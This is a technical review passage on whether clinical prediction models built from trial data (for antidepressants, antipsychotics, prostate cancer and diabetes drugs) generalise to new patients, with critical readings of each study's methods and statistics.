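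Within each study, researchers either assigned drugs at random or gave everyone the same drug, so no doctor matched drugs to patients. Pooling the studies weakens this protection, because a drug tested mainly in patients with milder illness would look better than an equally effective drug tested mainly in patients with long-term illness. Without placebo patients, the model also can't separate a drug's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway.

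### Combining 22 studies

The outcome was whether each patient reached remission. Because the studies measured depression on different scales, Benrimoh and colleagues used a standard cut-off for each: below 8 on the Hamilton scale, below 11 on the MADRS, and below 6 on the QIDS, a self-report questionnaire.

The predictors were harder to combine, because most came from single questions on these scales. The team grouped questions with the same meaning and converted the answers to a common range. One of their methods, equipercentile equating, matches answers by rank. Suppose one study rated insomnia from 0 to 2 and another from 0 to 6. If 60% of the answers in the first study were 1 or lower, a 1 would become the score with the same rank in the second study, perhaps a 4. This works when the patients in both studies slept about equally badly, but it would hide a real difference between the groups.

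The institute's and academic datasets had 1,415 predictors between them and the drug companies' had 624, but only 183 appeared in both groups. Removing those with more than half their values missing left 41, and an automatic selection step reduced these to 26. The final predictors were the choice of drug, age, sex, race or ethnicity, and symptoms such as guilt, insomnia and suicidal thoughts.

Each trial's data may have been nearly complete, but the pooled data had many gaps because the trials had collected different information. The team imputed each missing value five times and combined the results into one dataset. This is simpler to use than full multiple imputation but hides some of the uncertainty. They acknowledge that the predictions can only be as good as the imputation.

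### A final score for everyone

Benrimoh and colleagues report that no patient lacked an outcome. This is because they excluded everyone who spent less than two weeks in a study and used the last available score for everyone else, including patients who had dropped out.

This method, called last observation carried forward, treats the last score of a participant who leaves early as their final score. If a fifth of the participants left early, about 1,800 of the 9,042 labels would come from unfinished treatment. Drugs that cause more side effects would seem to produce fewer remissions, partly because more people left before the drug had time to work. Drugs tested in 14-week trials would also have an advantage over drugs tested in six-week trials.

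This choice is defensible because a drug that people can't tolerate has failed them, even if it might have helped later. Using the last score instead of the best one also keeps people who recover and relapse from being counted as in remission. And each label comes from a symptom score, whereas the record-based models had to infer improvement from prescriptions or from what a doctor happened to write.

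### How well the model predicted remission

The team trained a small neural network on 7,350 patients, tuned it on 817 and tested it on 875. The AUC was 0.65 on the test patients, which just met the team's target, and 0.62 on the tuning patients. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated. When the researchers grouped patients by predicted chance of remission, the observed rate differed from the predicted rate by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 8.7 at most.

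The model's predictions were correct for 60% of the test patients, while predicting that nobody would reach remission would have been correct for 57%. Of the patients the model predicted would reach remission, about 55% did. (The published table gives 64%, but that doesn't fit the other results, and two of its columns seem to be swapped.) The test patients were a random tenth of the patients in the same 22 studies, so this was internal validation.

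The model ranked escitalopram first more often than any other drug. Escitalopram also had the highest remission rate in the training data, and earlier reviews of trials rank it among the more effective antidepressants.

Benrimoh and colleagues estimated in two ways how much patients would gain if doctors followed the model. First, they averaged the highest of the ten predictions for each test patient, which gave 54%, compared with an actual remission rate of 43%. But the highest of ten uncertain estimates tends to be too high, because it is often the one with the largest upward error. Second, they looked at patients who happened to have received the drug that the model ranked first, and found that 55% of them had reached remission. These patients came from the data used to build and tune the model, so the result may partly reflect overfitting. It could also reflect escitalopram having been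 tested in trials where remission was easier to reach.

### Checking for bias

The team also checked whether the model unfairly underestimated any group's chance of remission. They compared average predicted and observed remission rates by sex, age group, and race or ethnicity, and treated a prediction more than five percentage points below the observed rate as a warning. They found no gap that large in any group with more than a small number of patients.

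The check was weak for the smaller groups. The data included only 185 Hispanic patients, 22 of them in the test set. Even with all 185, chance could move the observed remission rate by about seven points in either direction, which is more than the five-point limit. The check also measured only whether the model makes existing differences worse. If a group did badly in the trials because its members were poorer or had worse care, an accurate model would predict that they will do badly again. Benrimoh and colleagues note that the data lacked the socioeconomic information that might explain such differences.

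They also checked the effect of changing one symptom at a time. More severe suicidal thoughts lowered the predicted chance of remission and more weight loss raised it, in line with earlier research.

### The trial in clinics

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) then tested the model as part of a decision-support tool in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*. They recruited 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States and randomised the clinicians instead of the patients, so that no clinician would treat some patients with the tool and others without it. Neither the patients nor the raters who scored their symptoms knew which group the patients were in.

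The tool showed clinicians their patients' questionnaire results over time, guided them through the Canadian treatment guidelines, and listed the ten treatments by predicted chance of remission. Clinicians in the control group got the questionnaire results as PDF files and training in the same guidelines.

The analysis included the 61 of 74 eligible patients who had a second MADRS rating. In the group with the tool, 12 of 42 patients (29%) reached remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). Symptoms also improved faster with the tool, by 1.3 points a week compared with 0.4. The researchers had planned a larger trial but stopped early because delays during the covid-19 pandemic had used up their funding.

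The result depends heavily on the fact that none of the 19 control patients reached remission. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10%, or two patients, to do so. With two remissions, the same statistical test would give a p-value of about 0.19, and the difference would no longer be significant. The test also makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treats patients as independent even though patients who share a doctor often have similar outcomes.

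Dropout does not explain the difference. Eleven patients in the tool group and two in the control group had no second rating. If all of them are counted as not in remission, 12 of 53 patients in the tool group remitted and 0 of 21 in the control group, and the p-value is still about 0.02. Another problem is that clinicians knew their group when they recruited patients, and those with the tool recruited more than twice as many as those without it. They may have been more motivated or have chosen different patients.

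The trial can't show whether the model itself helped, because clinicians received it together with the guideline steps and the symptom charts. At the first treatment visit, 67% of clinicians opened the model's predictions, but only 7% did at the second. They kept using the guideline steps, which 80% opened at the second visit and 68% at the fourth. The designers meant the tool to be used this way, since the model only helps choose an initial drug. Any benefit after the first visits probably came from the other parts of the tool, unless the first choice of drug was what mattered. A trial that gave both groups the tool but hid the predictions from one group could settle the question.

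The patients also differed from those in the training data. All came from psychiatric practices, and about three quarters had recurrent depression. Only 12 of the 61 (20%) reached remission, compared with 43% in the pooled trials. The tool showed clinicians 43% as a baseline, so its predictions were probably too optimistic for these patients. The model also has no predictors for earlier treatments, so it can't account for a drug that has already failed.

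Aifred Health, the Montreal company that developed the tool, helped fund the work on the model. At least thirteen of the trial's authors, including Benrimoh, were employees or shareholders of the company, and others sat on its advisory board. The authors call for independent researchers to repeat the trial with more patients.

### Comparing the two routes

| Model | What counts as success | Patients | AUC |
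|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Same antidepressant for at least 90 days | 81,630 | 0.63–0.66 |
| Sheu and colleagues | Notes show improvement after 4–12 weeks | 17,556 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Benrimoh and colleagues | Last symptom score below the cut-off for remission | 9,042 | 0.65 |

Each AUC measures how well a model predicts its own label, and some labels are easier to predict for reasons unrelated to recovery, so the AUCs don't show that the model built on doctors' notes is the best of the three. If some doctors write down improvements more often than others, a model can raise its AUC by learning which patients see those doctors, as in the earlier example of two groups with the same risk. The AUC doesn't show how much of it comes from this effect.

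The patients differ too. The AID-ME team excluded people with mild depression, which made the remaining patients more alike and so harder to rank. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 models that cover two or more treatments and found AUCs from 0.59 to 0.95. The high values came mostly from small studies that used brain scans or similar measurements and had no external validation. Only seven of the 19 models were externally validated.

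A good AUC also doesn't mean that a model can choose a drug. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of recovery and another a 20% chance, whichever antidepressant they take. A model could rank these patients perfectly and still not help a doctor decide what to prescribe. He and colleagues found that most studies did not separate predictors of recovery in general from predictors of recovery on a particular drug. Hughes and colleagues compared the two and found no gain from drug-specific models. The AID-ME model gives each patient a separate prediction for each drug, with an average gap of 11 points between the best and the worst, but its AUC doesn't show whether those gaps are real.

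Records can contain more useful predictors, such as years of diagnoses and earlier antidepressants, while pooling the trials left the AID-ME team with 26 predictors and no treatment history. Trials have better outcome data, and their scheduled visits also provide early scores that a model can use. In one trial-based model that He and colleagues describe, the AUC rose from 0.70 with information from the start of treatment to 0.79 with scores up to week four and 0.84 with scores up to week six. Such a model could help a doctor decide whether to change the first drug, but not which drug to start with.

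Ordinary clinics could also collect symptom scores. Shawon and colleagues recommend that future models use scales such as the PHQ-9 in place of their ten-week rule. In the AID-ME trial, patients received email reminders to fill in the PHQ-9 every week for 12 weeks, and they completed 70% of the questionnaires. A clinic with a similar completion rate would have a measured outcome for many of the patients whose recovery never appears in its notes. It would still have to find out whether patients who stopped answering were better or worse.

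## Testing trial-derived models on new patients

Benrimoh and colleagues couldn't tell from their internal test whether their antidepressant model depends on something peculiar to the 22 studies used to build it, such as how those studies recruited people. To find out, researchers need to test the model on patients from a trial not used to build it, or from ordinary clinics. Many researchers start with another trial because clinics often don't measure outcomes.

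### Five schizophrenia trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested trial-derived models for antipsychotic drugs on new patients. Through the YODA Project, they obtained data from five trials, all funded by the drug company Janssen. The trials were unusually easy to compare because each assigned people with schizophrenia to a drug or a placebo, collected similar information about them at the start and rated their symptoms on the same scale four weeks later. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the others enrolled adults in their first episode, older adults and teenagers.

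The trials enrolled 1,962 people, but the researchers left out nearly a quarter of them for lack of a symptom score at four weeks. Of the remaining 1,513, 34% met a standard definition of remission. For each trial, the researchers built a model that predicted remission from 217 variables, including psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood tests and the assigned treatment. They used elastic net regression, which shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables, often to zero.

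The performance measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of people in remission and the share of people not in remission whom the model classifies correctly. A model that predicted remission for nobody would be correct for 66% of these patients, but its balanced accuracy would be (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing.

| Where the researchers tested the models | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Tests that beat chance |
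|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| In cross-validation within the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| On each of the other trials | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| On the fifth trial, after building on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two thirds of the drop from 0.72 to 0.54 happened inside the original trial, between the training data and cross-validation. That part is ordinary overfitting, which any developer who cross-validates would notice. The move to another trial lowered performance only from 0.60 to 0.54, but this erased more than half of the models' already small advantage over guessing.

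Some of the tests were also too small to detect predictions modestly better than chance. Only 24 of the 99 older adults reached remission, and with numbers that small, chance can shift balanced accuracy by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The average over 20 pairs of trials is less affected by chance, though, and the pattern was the same when the researchers used other definitions of improvement or a more flexible method.

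One of the three explanations Chekroud and colleagues offer is that the patients were too different. In the first-episode trial, 47% of patients reached remission, compared with 24% of the older adults. The three pairs of trials in which a model beat chance were all among the trials of adults, which fits this explanation, but these results did not consistently hold under other definitions of improvement.

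Another explanation is that the trials did not collect the right information, or enough of it. They left out social circumstances, which earlier research has linked to outcomes after a first episode of psychosis. With more participants, the models might also have captured finer differences between people.

The third explanation is that outcomes depend on context, such as how a trial recruits people, whom it admits and how its staff give the treatment. Everyone in a trial shares the same context, so a model built on one trial can't learn how context affects outcomes. Pooling four trials gives it only four contexts to learn from. The researchers note that large companies ran all five trials in similar ways, and that clinics would differ from one another more than these trials did.

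The study can't show which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy. If the trials missed something important about the patients, better data would help. If context matters most, it makes more sense to build and use a model in the same place. Chekroud and colleagues suggest testing such a model on patients who arrive at the same health system later, although it may still fail elsewhere.

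### Depression models that partly carried over

Adam Chekroud, who led the schizophrenia study, had earlier reported a more hopeful result in *Cross-trial prediction of treatment outcome in depression* (Chekroud, Zotti and colleagues, 2016). He and his colleagues built a model on data from STAR*D, in which 1,949 of 4,041 participants had completed treatment with the SSRI citalopram. The model predicted remission from 25 facts that patients could report themselves, and it was right for 64.6% of patients in cross-validation.

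They then tried the model on CO-MED, a separate trial. It was right for 59.6% of 151 patients on escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, and for 59.7% of 134 patients on escitalopram plus bupropion. Among 140 patients on venlafaxine plus mirtazapine, it was right for 51.4%, no better than chance. The researchers thought this suggested the model had learned something specific to drugs like citalopram. The groups are too small to establish that, because an eight-point gap between them would arise by chance about one time in six.

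Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications*, repeated another team's methods on STAR*D and then tested models on CAN-BIND-1, a Canadian trial of escitalopram. They later corrected their patient selection rules and results in *Correction* (Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which gives slightly lower figures for the Canadian patients. For remission in the Canadian patients, balanced accuracy was 70% to 73% and AUC was 0.76 to 0.78, depending on the type of model. This was as good as in cross-validation within STAR*D, where a comparable model had a balanced accuracy of 69% and an AUC of 0.77. For response, the AUC dropped from 0.73 in STAR*D to between 0.64 and 0.69 in the Canadian patients.

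These models did much better than the schizophrenia models, probably in part because they used symptom scores from the second week of treatment. Patients who have already improved by week two are more likely to be well by week eight, but those scores don't exist when a doctor first chooses a drug. The test was also small, with only 32 of the 178 Canadian patients reaching remission, so the true balanced accuracy could easily be eight points higher or lower.

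Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, compared models with and without early scores. They used CAN-BIND-1 and EMBARC, an American trial that assigned people to the SSRI sertraline or a placebo. Their basic model used age, sex, employment, body mass index, depression severity and loss of pleasure. A second added brain scans that measure how closely activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate follows activity in the rest of the cortex. A third replaced severity at the start with the change in severity over the first two weeks. The table gives AUCs for response.

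| Predictors | Built on CAN-BIND-1, tested on EMBARC's sertraline group | Built on CAN-BIND-1, tested on EMBARC's placebo group | Built on EMBARC's sertraline group, tested on CAN-BIND-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known before treatment | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| The same facts plus brain scans | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Facts including early change in symptoms | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Models using facts known before treatment predicted outcomes in new patients only slightly better than guessing. Adding brain scans improved the predictions a little, but each group had only 110 to 138 people, so any of these AUCs could be off by about 0.1. Few clinics scan the brains of people with depression, so a model that needs scans would also be hard to use.

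The placebo column matters most for choosing a drug. Everyone in CAN-BIND-1 received escitalopram, yet both the basic model built on its data and the model with early scores predicted improvement on a placebo at least as well as improvement on sertraline. The patterns that carried over to new patients probably predict who tends to get better, whichever treatment they receive.

### A prostate cancer model in hospital records

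A different trial still resembles the original, since both select their participants and measure predictors on a schedule. *Assessment of a Clinical Trial–Derived Survival Model* (Coquet, Bievre and colleagues, 2021) tested a trial-derived model on hospital records, which differ more from the original trial. The patients were men whose prostate cancer had spread and kept growing despite hormone treatment.

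The model came from the 2015 DREAM challenge, an open contest to predict these men's survival from trial data. The contest scored entries by integrated AUC, which is the AUC for ranking men who had died by a given time above men who were still alive, averaged over times from 6 to 30 months. The winning model combined many Cox regressions and scored 0.768 on the contest's test data.

Coquet and colleagues rebuilt the model using data from 1,600 men in three of the trials and applied it to records from Stanford. No diagnosis code exists for this stage of the disease, so they selected men who had received certain drugs or whose level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of the cancer, had risen twice in a row during hormone treatment. This gave 513 of the 17,322 men with prostate cancer. The researchers read the charts of 30 of the 513 and found that the selection was right for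 83%, so perhaps one in six of the 513 were wrongly included.

The model used 101 predictors, but ten were not in the records. Three of these were among the model's ten most important: a score for how well the patient copes with daily activities, whether the cancer had reached the liver, and whether it had reached the lymph nodes. The researchers dropped seven more because most men had no usable value for them. To run the trial model, they estimated all 17 from the other data. They then built new models on the records with the remaining 84 predictors or fewer.

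| Model | Predictors | Average integrated AUC in ten parts of the main data | Integrated AUC in the held-out tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the trials | 101, with 17 estimated | 0.722 | 0.398 |
| Built on the records | 84 | 0.762 | not given |
| Built on the records, best version | 25 | 0.792 | 0.596 |

On the main data, the trial model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.768 to 0.722, even though some of its predictors were missing. Its AUC on the held-out tenth was 0.398, which is worse than chance and means that men with higher predicted risk tended to live longer.

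The held-out tenth contained only about 51 men. The ten parts of the main data were about the same size, at 46 men each, and the trial model's scores on them had a standard deviation of 0.118, so a score from a group this small will often be off by 0.1 or more by chance. But the model's held-out score of 0.398 is 2.7 standard deviations below its average, which is a large gap for chance alone. Overfitting can't explain it, because the model's weights came from other patients. The best record-based model also scored two standard deviations below its own average on the same men, so they may have been unusually hard to rank.

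The record-based model's score of 0.792 is probably too high as well, because the researchers tried several sets of predictors and reported the best one. They conclude that the trial model did not generalise, and they report a p-value below 0.001 for the gap between it and the retrained model, which is hard to reconcile with a test on about 51 men. Their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that retraining on local records helped in both comparisons, and 51 patients are too few to estimate well by how much. A larger hospital network could settle the question by testing both models on enough patients to include several hundred deaths.

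Important predictors would be missing from the hospital's data regardless of the size of the test. A developer could have found this before building the model by comparing the trial's case report form with the hospital's data fields. Following Pajouheshnia and colleagues' advice to leave out predictors that clinics don't collect would have removed all three predictors.

The two groups of men also differed in ways that choosing different predictors would not fix. At the starting point for prediction, 99% of the trial participants were receiving docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, compared with 10% of the Stanford patients. The trial participants also had higher PSA levels, and both differences suggest that the trials followed men from a later point in the disease. The Stanford patients were older, with 37% aged 75 or over compared with 24% of the trial participants, and had more other illnesses.

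Coquet and colleagues tested the models for ethnic bias. At the same risk score, Black and Hispanic men had more chronic conditions and higher PSA levels than white and Asian men, which could mean that the models underestimated their risk. Both the trial model and the record-based model showed this pattern, so switching to local data did not remove it. The groups were small, with 24 Black and 42 Hispanic men in the records and only 14 Hispanic men in the trials.

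### Choosing between two diabetes drugs

A model for choosing a treatment, unlike one that only predicts who will die, has to predict the difference between a patient's outcomes under two treatments. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient at the same time. Venkatasubramaniam, Mateen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity*, tested such a model outside the trials used to build it.

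The researchers wanted to predict which of two types of drug for type 2 diabetes, SGLT2 inhibitors or DPP4 inhibitors, would lower a patient's HbA1c more. They trained their models on data from 1,428 participants in two trials that had assigned the drugs at random. They chose 11 predictors that both the trials and general practices usually record, such as age, body mass index, kidney function and HbA1c before treatment. The main model was a regression in which the weight of each predictor could differ between the drugs. The predicted benefit of one drug over the other is the difference between the patient's predicted HbA1c on each.

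They tested the model on British general practice records of 18,741 patients who had started one of the drugs. They grouped these patients by predicted benefit. Within each group, they compared those who had received an SGLT2 inhibitor with those who had received a DPP4 inhibitor, adjusting for recorded differences between them. If the model is right, the observed difference in each group should fall in the predicted range.

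| Predicted to do better on | Predicted extra fall in HbA1c (mmol/mol) | Patients | Observed extra fall on that drug (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLT2 inhibitor | 10 or more | 1,173 | 10.7 (8.4 to 13.0) |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | 5 to 10 | 4,503 | 7.6 (6.6 to 8.6) |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | 3 to 5 | 3,517 | 5.0 (4.0 to 5.9) |
| SGLT2 inhibitor | 0 to 3 | 6,128 | 2.3 (1.6 to 3.0) |
| DPP4 inhibitor | 0 to 3 | 2,972 | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.1) |
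| DPP4 inhibitor | 3 or more | 448 | 2.9 (−0.6 to 6.5) |

The agreement is close for patients predicted to do better on SGLT2 inhibitors. The paper's abstract gives different group sizes, such as 3.7% of patients for the top group where the table implies 6.3%, but the observed benefits are similar. The researchers also say the model reliably finds people who do better on DPP4 inhibitors, but the last two rows give less support for that because both intervals include zero. The model distinguished between patients who would gain a lot from SGLT2 inhibitors and patients for whom the choice of drug hardly mattered to blood sugar.

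The success is more impressive because the practice patients had higher HbA1c before treatment, averaging 72 to 77 mmol/mol depending on the drug, compared with 64 in the trials. SGLT2 inhibitors lowered HbA1c by about 2 mmol/mol more than DPP4 inhibitors in a typical trial participant and by 4.5 mmol/mol more in the practices. The model could predict much of that increase because HbA1c before treatment was one of the strongest predictors of the benefit.

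The team also tried a causal forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees to find groups in which the effect of treatment differs. Its predictions varied too little between patients. In the 8,676 patients with a predicted benefit of 3 to 5, the observed benefit was 6.0. The model also did not identify any group that clearly did better on DPP4 inhibitors. With 1,428 participants and 11 well-chosen predictors, the simpler method worked better.

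This problem was probably easier than predicting recovery from schizophrenia or depression, for several reasons. The outcome is a blood test that trials and clinics measure in the same way, and clinics routinely collect all 11 predictors. The evaluation also compared two active drugs, and Wang and colleagues found that records tend to agree with trials in such comparisons.

The records were still incomplete. The researchers excluded 14,930 patients with no HbA1c result after treatment and 8,136 with a missing predictor, so they tested the model on 45% of the patients who otherwise qualified. Giving more weight to patients who resembled those with missing results did not change the findings, but this weighting corrects only for recorded differences. Doctors also chose the drugs, possibly for reasons they did not record. Blood sugar is a surrogate outcome, and the choice between these drugs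 also depends on side effects and on heart and kidney health.

In the same field, *A five drug class model using routinely available clinical features* describes a model developed in the reverse order, built on English general practice records and tested on three trials. The model uses nine routine predictors to choose between five types of diabetes drug. The records supplied far more patients than the trials could, while in the trials doctors' preferences could not influence who got which drug. One of the three, TriMaster, is a crossover trial, in which each participant takes several drugs in turn, so it comes closer than any other design to showing the same person's outcomes on different drugs.

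### Trial patients' better prognosis

Cancer researchers have directly studied how well trial results apply to patients with a worse outlook. ESMO's *Real-World Patients with Cancer Show Lower Survival Times and Treatment-Associated Survival Benefits* (2025) describes TrialTranslator, a method that re-creates trials using medical records. Its developers used a nationwide American database from Flatiron Health to re-create 11 landmark trials of treatments for four common types of advanced cancer.

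They first trained machine-learning models to predict how long patients with each cancer would live, and divided the patients into low-, medium- and high-risk groups. Then they emulated each trial separately in the three groups. Low-risk and medium-risk patients lived about as long as the trial participants and gained about as much from the treatment. High-risk patients died sooner and gained less.

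Trial entry rules explain part of the difference between trial participants and other patients, but this result suggests that participants also have a better prognosis than the rules require. Part of the smaller benefit in other patients would occur even if the drugs lengthened survival by the same percentage in both groups. If a treatment lengthens survival by 30%, a patient who would have lived 12 months gains 3.6 months, and one who would have lived five months gains 1.5. A model that predicts the benefit in months and learned only from patients like the first will overestimate the benefit for patients like the second.

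The emulations rely on adjusting for recorded facts, and Fan and colleagues' heart failure study showed how badly that can go wrong. The emulated results in low-risk patients agreed with the trials, which is somewhat reassuring, but doctors may choose treatments for their sickest patients for reasons the records don't contain. The developers have published calculators that sort patients into the risk groups. In The ASCO Post's *Novel AI Platform May Help Identify Patients Likely to Benefit Most*, Ravi Parikh, one of the senior researchers, explains that doctors and patients could use them to decide whether a trial's results apply to an individual. A model developer could also check how many high-risk patients a trial contains before training on it.

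### Adjusting a trial model to local patients

If a trial model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high or too low overall, a developer can recalibrate it. The simplest method multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same number. In the AID-ME clinics, 20% of patients reached remission, compared with 43% in the trials used to build the model. These rates correspond to odds of 0.25 and 0.75, so the multiplier is about a third. A 60% predicted chance of remission (odds of 1.5) becomes 33% (odds of 0.5), and a 30% chance becomes about 12%.

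A second correction adjusts the spread of the predictions, which helps when they are too extreme, as they would be if a clinic measured blood pressure less precisely than the trial did. These corrections require estimating only one or two numbers from local data, so a few hundred patients may be enough. They don't change the order of the patients or the AUC, so recalibration could not have fixed the schizophrenia models.

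Retraining estimates every weight again, which can change how the model ranks patients but needs data from many more patients. A closed testing procedure is a formal way to decide how much to change a model. It first tests whether a fully retrained model fits the local data significantly better than the original. If not, the original is kept. Otherwise, the procedure compares the retrained model with the simplest recalibration, then with the two-number version, and stops at the first that fits about as well. *Validation of an algorithm for selection of SGLT2 and DPP4 inhibitors* applies this procedure to another model for choosing between the two types of diabetes drug, separately for white, Black, South Asian and mixed or other ethnic groups in British general practice.

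All these adjustments need local outcomes, and a clinic's EMR may record them badly. Suppose a trial model correctly predicts an average risk of 10% for a group of patients, but the local EMR captures only 60% of the events. The recorded rate is 6%, so the model appears to overestimate risk, and recalibration will wrongly lower its average prediction to 6%. Recalibrating to an EMR makes sense for deaths and for blood tests that nearly everyone gets. For outcomes that are recorded only if patients come back, it would be better to measure the outcome in a random sample of local patients and recalibrate to that.

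Another way to combine the sources is to take treatment effects from trials and everything else from records. *Long‐term outcomes following alternative second‐line oral glucose‐lowering treatments* does this in a simulation of diabetes drugs in England. It takes the drugs' effects from trials and pooled analyses of trials, and the patients and their usual treatment from British records. It then compares the simulation's predictions with the complications in general practice records and recalibrates the simulation where necessary.

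If a drug cuts the risk of a complication by a fifth, it prevents two complications per 100 patients where the local risk without it is 10%, and five where that risk is 25%. This calculation holds only if the relative effect is the same in the clinic as it was in the trial, which records alone can't confirm.

### Predicting effects for patients in no trial

Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, developed a method that uses differences between trials to estimate how far a new clinic might differ from all of them, rather than assuming the effect is the same everywhere. They applied it to the antidepressants duloxetine and vortioxetine, using four trials with 1,847 participants on either drug.

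The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers build a separate model for each trial that estimates the difference between the drugs for people with given characteristics, such as age, weight and other illnesses. For a particular patient, this gives four estimates, one per trial. In the second stage, they average the four, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and measure how much the estimates disagree beyond what chance would produce. The prediction for a new setting is then the interval

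average ± t × √(SE² + θ²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, θ² is the variance between trials, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials. The value of t is close to 2 with many trials and 2.3 with ten, but 4.3 with four, because four trials give very little information about how much settings vary.

Brantner and colleagues made predictions for 2,172 patients in the Duke health system's EMR who had at least moderate depression and had been prescribed duloxetine or vortioxetine. They predicted that duloxetine would lower every patient's score on the 60-point MADRS depression scale more than vortioxetine would, by an average of 2.5 points. But the intervals around these predictions were 8.5 points wide on average, and only 38 patients (1.75%) had an interval that excluded zero.

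The wide intervals are a strength of the method because they guard against overconfident recommendations. Within the four trials, 34% of participants had an interval that excluded zero, which would have suggested that the better drug was known for them. Once the researchers allowed for a new setting, almost none did. The researchers also found no strong evidence that the difference between the drugs varied from person to person, except perhaps with age. The trials therefore offer little basis for a personal recommendation between these two drugs.

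Even these cautious intervals may be too narrow, because the method assumes that the trials included people like every patient at Duke, and that Duke differs from the trials about as much as the trials differ from each other. In the EMR, 61% of patients had a record of anxiety, compared with less than 4% in each trial, and 21% had diabetes, compared with less than 5%. Over half had a record of taking an antidepressant, compared with 2% to 34% in the trials. In simulations, the intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should, but less often for patients whose ages were far from the trial average.

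The trials may also have favoured duloxetine. Two of them excluded people who had already failed to respond to it, but nobody could have already failed on vortioxetine, which was still experimental. The outcome was each patient's last available score, which causes problems when people drop out. The two sources measured depression on different scales, so the researchers classified severity before treatment only as "moderate" or "severe".

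Brantner and colleagues ignored which drug the Duke patients had received and how they fared, because they wanted a method that works before a clinic has any outcome data. Their predictions for Duke therefore remain untested. Checking them would require follow-up symptom scores from patients on each drug and a way to account for why each patient received that drug.
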